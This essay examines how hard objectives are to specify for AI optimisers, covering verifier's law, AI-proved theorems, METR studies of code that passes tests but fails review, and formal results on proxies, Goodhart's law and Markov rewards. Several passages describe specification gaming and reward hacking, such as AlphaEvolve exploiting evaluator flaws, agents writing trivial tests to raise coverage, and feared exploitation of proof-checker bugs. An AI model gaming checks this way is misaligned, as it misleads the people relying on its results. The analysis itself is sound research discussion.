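Many answers are easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Some tasks are the other way round. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses both examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

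1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check produces a graded score, so it can rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's reason is that a fast check lets training make more adjustments to the network, and an accurate, graded one makes each adjustment carry more information. He adds that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics contest or test cases for a program, which is specification in the sense used here.

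Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, similarly claimed in November 2025 that how good AI gets at a job depends on how much it can practise. To practise, it has to be able to start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and the better programs go into a pool that the model draws on for its next proposals. One task was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Given the positions and angles of the small hexagons, a computer can quickly check that none overlap and measure the hexagon around them. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931. A far more valuable result was a scheduling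 rule that, according to DeepMind, freed up 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Wei also points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with.

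Two of the five properties also assume that people have already done the difficult part of the specification. Rittel and Webber's freeway lacks the first, because residents disagree about what a good route would be. Lipton's machine doctor lacks the fourth, because nobody has a measure that closely follows the quality of a patient's life. Even if Wei's law is entirely true, it doesn't solve either problem.

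### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

An open conjecture nearly has the first four properties, especially if somebody has written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and what came before. A conjecture written in Lean is therefore a complete objective, and the kernel can verify whether a proof meets it.

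Mathematicians had an objective of this kind in the Riemann hypothesis before they had a proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that if ζ(s) = 0, then s either is a negative even number or has real part exactly ½. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the statement is compact but mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal version of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

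On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

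Other results came at a pace that would have seemed implausible a year earlier. In September, an Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this was the last item on a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It states that the permanent of a square grid of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, another quantity calculated from the grid. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a "warmup" to the hardest question in the field since the late 1970s.

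These results are strong evidence for the premise, because machines met exact objectives that generations of mathematicians had not. But for the Riemann hypothesis, "sooner or later" meant 167 years. Its statement was as clear in 1859 as it is now, and the recent change was in the optimiser.

### Exactly stated problems that stay hard

OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how often an exact statement of a problem is enough for a model to solve it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. These groups represent solutions or progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another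 27%. By that count, the model fully solved roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those it was given. OpenAI had announced a 45% success rate on an earlier set, so the success rate probably depends heavily on the choice of problems.

A rate of 9% on problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve is remarkable, and it would surely rise with more effort. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, while Alpöge guided Claude for months. Still, the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems, even though it had a stated objective for each.

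For some problems there are also theoretical reasons to expect difficulty. Suppose the question is whether the delivery van can visit its 148 stops in under 80 kilometres. Given a route that does, a computer can confirm it almost instantly by adding up the distances. The class **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions of this kind, where every correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The delivery problem is NP-hard, and in more than 50 years nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. For n = 148 stops, a method that takes n² steps needs 21,904, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 4 × 10^44. Finding the shortest route is harder still,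 since measuring a route does not show that no shorter one exists.

The P versus NP question, whether polynomial-time methods exist for NP-hard problems, was still open in late November 2026. Aaronson put the chance that they don't exist at 96%, having lowered his estimate a little in October, when Anthropic and OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that the exponent for any method would grow at least in proportion to n. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

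The algorithm will not help anyone plan a delivery route. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version does something more sophisticated than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. Theorists care about how running time grows in the limit, and by that measure the result is a major advance, but here that measure is no guide to useful speed.

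NP-hardness describes the worst case, which firms rarely face. Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-hard problems, including travelling-salesman routes. In his view, a proof of NP-hardness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches. So NP-hardness is a weak objection to Etzioni's premise, unless the premise requires the best route every time rather than a good one.

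For some problems, there is also a limit to how close a fast method can get to the optimum. Suppose we want to divide the people in a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible cross between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible number. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this makes guaranteeing even slightly more NP-hard, and that similar limits hold for many other optimisation problems. By proving the conjecture, which was itself an exactly stated objective, the model showed that fast methods can get only so close to the optimum on many others unless P equals NP.

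### Decades on the minimum spanning tree

Researchers can also struggle with a problem for decades even if it isn't NP-hard. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable at the lowest total cost, and each possible cable has a price. This is the minimum-spanning-tree problem. One method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and buy each one unless its two towns are already connected. If A–B costs 1, B–C costs 2, A–C costs 3 and C–D costs 4, the company buys the first two, skips A–C and buys C–D, for a total of 7.

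This always gives the cheapest network, and it is fast, but sorting the cables takes slightly more than linear time (time proportional to the number of cables). Computer scientists wanted a linear-time method that made no random choices. Their best method without random choices exceeded linear time only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. They also had a linear-time method that made random choices, and another that checked a proposed network in linear time. Aaronson says the remaining gap was a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

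Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved the problem on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra), and that they verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The same model helped with some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest paths from one point in a network to all the others.

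Finding the cheapest network has been easy for as long as there have been computers. Finding the fastest method of doing so was an equally precise objective, but scoring a candidate method meant proving something about its behaviour on every possible network, and for decades no candidate succeeded.

Etzioni's premise is consistent with this history, partly because "sooner or later" sets no deadline. Wei's law is similarly hard to refute, since someone can always suggest that an unsolved task was not "possible to solve". Either claim is only informative about a particular problem if it includes a timescale, and past problems have taken anywhere from an afternoon to more than a century to solve. It seems safer to treat both as descriptions of a strong tendency, which has become much stronger since 2025, than as laws.

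### Objectives that mislead the search

Sometimes the objective itself keeps an optimiser from the solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm made new networks by copying and slightly altering the ones that scored best. In one version of the experiment, a robot scored well if it finished close to the goal. In the other, the score ignored the goal and rewarded novelty. A robot that finished at position x received

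ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations. The score is high when a robot ends up somewhere that few others have been.

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, while the real path led away from it for a long stretch. Search by distance solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Choosing robots at random solved it in 4, so the distance score was no better than having no score. Both methods solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for search by distance.

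The distance score failed because it rewarded robots for driving into a dead end and pressing against the wall nearest the goal. A robot that had started along the right path was further from the goal in a straight line, so the algorithm discarded it. With the novelty score, robots no longer scored well for reaching the dead end once a few had been there, so the algorithm kept the robots that went elsewhere.

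A score like this is **deceptive**, because improving it leads away from the solution. The distance score worked as a test, since a robot at distance zero has arrived, but it was a bad guide for getting there. This is a problem for Wei's fifth property, because a graded score is useful only if better partial solutions tend to lie on the way to complete ones.

Novelty search also required a specification. Lehman and Stanley had to choose what should vary, and their choice, the robot's finishing position, worked well for a maze. When they opened up the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the goal either, because the robots could wander off to endless new places.

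In a later book, Stanley and Lehman argued that exploring is a better way to approach ambitious goals in general. *No more objective functions?* summarises the argument with the example of someone who wants to reach Mars and climbs a tree, which brings them closer but doesn't help them get there. The first computers needed vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were studying electricity. These examples show that useful steps can be hard to recognise in advance. They don't show that exploring usually works better than aiming at a goal, because nobody has counted the explorations that led nowhere, and Alpöge and Claude were aiming at something. Practical systems tend to combine the two. AlphaEvolve has an explicit score but also keeps a varied pool of programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

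### Code that passes its tests

Wei says that a team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly check that it works. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, has studied how much such a check misses.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experienced developers needed a little over an hour on average for tasks like these. METR ran the tests that the project's own developers had written for each task, and also reviewed the code by hand to see whether the project could merge it (accept it into the shared code) as it stood. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was fit to merge. METR estimated that even when the code passed, a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring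 it up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

The agent often got the main functionality right. But it wrote too few tests of its own, left out documentation, or produced code that broke the project's conventions and would be awkward for others to maintain. The developers' tests covered none of this, and the developers had never needed them to, because contributors already knew the projects' standards.

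The 38% is a very rough figure because it comes from only 18 tasks and one agent. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and the tests that came with their fixes. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of these. After adjusting for this approval rate, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

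Both studies used agents from 2024 and 2025, and today's are far better programmers. METR also cautioned that the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. That seems right, but writing better instructions means specifying the goal better. The agents met the goal as stated, without cheating, but the statement was incomplete. Some of what was missing could go into a written rubric for a model to apply.

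### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof covers every case, while a test suite checks a program only on selected inputs, so the gap between test and goal is smaller in mathematics. The remaining gap is between the theorem as stated and what it was meant to express.

One example is problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns sets of whole numbers of 3 or more, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different items from a list of all the powers of each base. For example, 25 = 3² + 4². In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, which returned a complete Lean proof after about six hours.

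Some people celebrated the solution of a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that hosts the list, then pointed out that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem. The website's wording followed two 1997 papers by Erdős and allowed 1 to count as a power, as d⁰. An earlier paper by Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder question that excluded 1.

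If 1 counts, the proof is short. Take any item x on the list. The powers of d smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on up to some d^(m−1), where d^m ≥ x, and they add up to

(d^m − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So no item on the list is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the smaller items. By Brown's criterion, a standard result, every positive whole number is then a sum of different items. If 1 doesn't count, each base's sum falls by 1 and the argument fails. The claim can then be false, since powers of even bases add up only to even numbers, which is why the earlier paper also required that the bases have no common factor.

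Nobody can be sure which version Erdős had in mind in 1997. Aristotle correctly proved the statement on the website. The only sign of trouble was that the problem was much easier than people expected, and someone who knew the earlier paper had to explain why.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, describes a similar "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup of a problem. For instance, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at a grid of points, the system could find functions that dipped below zero between those points.

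*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on his Xena blog, gives a small example of a misstatement. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

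An expert can spot this mistake at once in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has now used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against an error that makes a statement false, as in the Fermat example, but much weaker evidence against one that makes it easier to prove, as in problem 124.

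Sometimes the formal statement covers less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Szeider found a milder case in OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where the Lean code states the result correctly but with a weaker bound than the paper's.

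The Riemann hypothesis avoided these problems because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of it before any proof existed. When Alpöge's code appeared, volunteers put that statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem the code proved. They also had to worry about bugs in the proof checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had found a series of them that year, in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and that people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. He had not seen an agent do this unasked. Even so, he wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

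Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean does not test for that. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without help from AI. Mathematicians may come to understand these results by studying the proofs, but until they do, the proofs meet the stated objective and only part of the goal.

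### Specifications for verified software

Programmers can use Lean and similar tools to prove that a program meets a formal specification. Until recently they seldom did, because the proofs took so much work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that AI would soon write such proofs cheaply, and that the challenge would then shift to writing the specification. The first half of his prediction looks sound given the mathematics of 2026, when Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone came to 13 million lines.

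The second half is plausible too, because specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of names, and we require only that its output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. We also have to say that the output must contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times, which a person wouldn't think to mention to an assistant.

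Unlike sorting, most software has no agreed definition of correct behaviour. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean, following a standard exercise for comparing web tools. The developer defined correctness as passing the exercise's two official test suites, then proved a few further properties of the code. The developer's answer to whether such an app can be "correct by construction" was "Partly". The tests still define most of what the website has to do, so the gap that METR found could also arise here.

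Kleppmann expects AI to help with specifications too, by translating them between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who work on formal mathematics, welcome the new tools in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but warn that trying to formalise everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. Mathematicians mostly agree on what a definition should capture, but a company that wants a formal specification of its payroll system would first have to find out what its managers, its employees and the tax office each think the system should do.

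## Why an objective is hard to write down

Even one person who knows what they want may be unable to state it as an objective, for several reasons. Some of these reasons support Etzioni's premise much better than others.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research in the field uses established benchmarks, for which someone else has already defined the reward. Researchers can therefore work for years without having to define one. Teams that apply deep reinforcement learning to a real task have to define their own, and Roy concludes that there is no universal way to do it well.

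### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how we do it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. To write an objective function, a person has to state what makes one outcome better than another, and they may be unable to do so even when they judge outcomes well.

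People also struggle to put numbers on things they can describe. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes a remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on a household robot "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". Both are clearly bad, but a robot that has to trade them off against speed needs a figure for each.

Tacit knowledge is an obstacle to writing an objective by hand, but not necessarily to obtaining one, because people can supply judgements instead of a definition. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise, so researchers trained a second model to predict human judgements and used its output as the reward.

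This reply assumes that people's judgements are steady enough for a fixed function to reproduce. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that the rewards people give a learner tend to depend on its whole pattern of behaviour, not only on what it has just done. For instance, a trainer might praise a clumsy first attempt and ignore an identical attempt a week later.

### Requirements that nobody thinks to list

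John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, imagined giving someone the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river. The solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't mention whether the boat has oars or is free of leaks. Nobody could list all the conditions under which a boat will get people across a river, and McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

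Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the difficulty of specifying a goal in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who has a device that brings about any outcome they specify. They wish for her to be far away from the building, and an explosion throws her body clear. They could add that she must be alive and unhurt, but the wish would still permit other outcomes they would hate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) states the general premise that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit.

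McCarthy's remedy for the puzzle was to let a program assume that the only obstacles are the ones it has reason to believe exist. This works for facts because most obstacles that nobody mentions are absent. A similar assumption fails for goals because anything left out of an objective function has a value of zero, so an optimiser will sacrifice it for any gain in what the function includes.

A stronger objection is that the list only has to cover what the optimiser can bring about. A route planner can't blow up a building, so its designers needn't forbid that. The list may be quite short for a narrow job. METR found only a few familiar kinds of fault, such as missing documentation, in AI-written code that had passed its tests.

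*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises both the worry and the objection. It measures in bits how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. Its first result is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless this number is astronomical. Its second is that even a few bits are enough to improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a device that can do anything than for a delivery van. The second result shows that a suitable constraint exists, but not how tight it must be.

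### Omitted qualities and the resources they use

Leaving something out of an objective is harmless if changing that thing would not improve the score on the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that changing it often would, because the omitted things use resources that could go to the things the objective includes.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L qualities, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each with some minimum level. True value U(s) and resource use C(s) both rise whenever any quality rises, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. A person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the qualities and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, always through possible states, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

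Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted quality is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a quality that counts toward its score. The score would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a café divides 12 hours of staff time a day between cooking, service and cleaning. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The proxy, perhaps a customer rating, counts only cooking and service.

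| Hours on cooking, service and cleaning | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value rises at first, because the café was spending too much time on cleaning, but then falls as cleaning drops to zero.

The café's loss is limited because it can't clean for less than zero hours. The second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. If an omitted quality can fall far enough, optimising any such proxy will eventually bring true value down to u or below, however low we set u. This holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, usually because of diminishing returns.

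The loss can be severe if each quality s instead adds −e^(−s) to the true value and can fall below zero, as a bank balance can. With the total still 12, the state (6, 6, 0) has a true value of about −1. Moving to (11, 11, −10) raises the proxy by 0.005 and lowers the true value to about −22,000.

The theorems assume that the robot can always gain more of a quality included in the objective by giving up some of an omitted one. This is often false. For example, a shorter delivery route usually burns less fuel, so a firm that leaves fuel out of its objective will tend to save it anyway. When the assumption holds, people respond to incentives in a similar way to the robot. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are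 easy to measure.

The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating it can help, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. They define the sensitivity of a quality as the extra true value from spending slightly more resources on it. In the café this is 1/(2√s) per hour, so at (3, 3, 6) an extra hour is worth about 0.29 in cooking or service and 0.20 in cleaning. The proxy is right to count cooking and service at that point. At (4, 4, 4) an extra hour is worth 0.25 in all three. If the robot then moves more hours out of cleaning, cleaning becomes worth the most, so the owner should stop the robot at (4, 4, 4) or change the proxy.

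Another remedy is to hold the omitted qualities constant, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. From (3, 3, 6), the café could hold service constant and trade cooking against cleaning, reaching (4.5, 3, 4.5), worth 5.97. It could then hold cleaning constant and trade cooking against service, reaching (3.75, 3.75, 4.5), worth 5.99. Further steps of this kind bring the value closer to 6. But the owner would have to know about all three qualities and which of them matters most at each stage, and the proxy was supposed to make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

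### Goodhart's law

The café illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about how Britain managed its money supply. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), his original version was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

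Someone who watched the café only as it went from (3, 3, 6) to (4, 4, 4) would see the rating and the true value rise together, and could reasonably make the rating a target. The two rose together only because there was cleaning time to spare, and pursuing the target used up that time. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings.

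A measure can fail in more than one way, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives examples from programming. An agent that maximises test coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests run, ends up writing trivial tests that run the lines without checking them. As in the café example, the measure is useful only up to a point. In another case, the measure is a symptom of quality rather than a cause. Programmers who write tests have usually thought carefully about their code, but a language model can write passing tests without that careful thought.

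*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the real target. It recommends testing a proxy under the pressure it will face in use, because a correlation in ordinary data is only limited evidence. For the café, this would mean testing the rating on a day like (5, 5, 2) before adopting it.

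### How rarely a simplified reward is safe

Omission is one way to simplify an objective, and Skalse and colleagues asked how often any simplification is safe, in the sense that no change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their main theorem concerns robots that can act at random, with any probabilities they like. For these, a proxy is safe only if it is constant, and so useless, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. (A constant true reward would also be safe, since nothing would then matter.)

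Randomness can make a safe proxy unsafe. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But a robot that cleans the attic with probability ½ and otherwise does nothing scores ½ on both rewards, while one that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher.

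The proof is simplest for robots that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies. Let π* be a policy that is best on both rewards and π⊥ one that is worst on both. Any pair of rewards that is not hackable must have both policies. Let π_λ be the policy that follows π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. Any other policy π scores the same as some mixture π_α on the proxy and some mixture π_β on the true reward. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. If α and β are equal for every π, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

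The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. Safe simplifications can exist when the set of policies is finite, under conditions that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected. But with only two policies that differ in true value, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rate them equally, so it can't safely simplify the true reward. Even with a few more policies, the options are limited. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states, two actions and four non-random policies. For each possible ranking of the policies, a reward could treat only two of the six pairs as equally good without treating all four policies as equally good.

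They infer that nobody can safely reward a narrow task without encoding broad human values, because the narrow reward will always be hackable with respect to those values. But they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reward for washing dishes as a hackable proxy for human welfare partly because a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked, and they cite experiments with deliberately imperfect proxies in which hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid it.

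*Correlated Proxies* offers a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the ordinary one. The café's rating is hackable by this definition, because maximising it lowers the true reward from 5.91 to 4.90. If the café had started by spending all 12 hours on cleaning, which is worth only 3.46, maximising the rating would have been an improvement. This definition seems more useful for deciding whether to use a proxy, though the stricter one is still right for somebody who wants a guarantee.

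### Goals that do not fit the standard format

Reinforcement learning usually needs its objective expressed as a number that the learner receives at each step. The learner tries to maximise the total, often giving later steps less weight. The number is a **Markov reward** if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the state of the world, the action and perhaps the state that follows. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising the expected total of a single reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

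Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. In one version of their result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if those policies, and no others, earn the maximum. In one of their examples of a task that can't be expressed, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but the state records only its position.

In a smaller example, the robot has to press a different colour in each of two rooms, which both have a red and a blue button. For both "red, then blue" and "blue, then red" to earn the maximum, the two buttons must be equally good in the first room and equally good in the second. But then "red, then red" also earns the maximum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward can make exactly the acceptable policies best only if someone can list the acceptable actions for each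 state separately.

This also happens with randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues generated 200 for each setting in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The share with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The main reply is that a richer description of the state often solves the problem. If the state includes the direction of the robot's last move, the designer can reward the robot for continuing in that direction and penalise it for turning. In *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025), a robot earns a reward the first time it gets within a certain distance of its goal. Its position doesn't show whether it has already been that close, but a state that also records its closest distance so far does. Reward machines, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic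 Reward Machines* (2025) describes, add this kind of memory systematically.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward exists exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the person's preference between them but may not reverse it. The two-room task violates the fifth, because after pressing red it is better to press blue, and after pressing blue it is better to press red.

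Extra memory doesn't help with a goal that violates one of the other four axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants to save as much time as possible, provided that its expected safety score is not below zero. Route A saves 5 minutes and scores 0, B saves 6 and scores −1, and C saves nothing and scores 1. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the safety rule. Then suppose it tosses a coin each morning and takes C on heads. If it takes A on tails, it saves 2.5 minutes on average. If it takes B on tails, it saves 3 minutes on average and its expected safety score is exactly 0, which meets the rule, so it now prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can express the firm's goal, even though the goal is sensible.

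Other formats can express such goals, but Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

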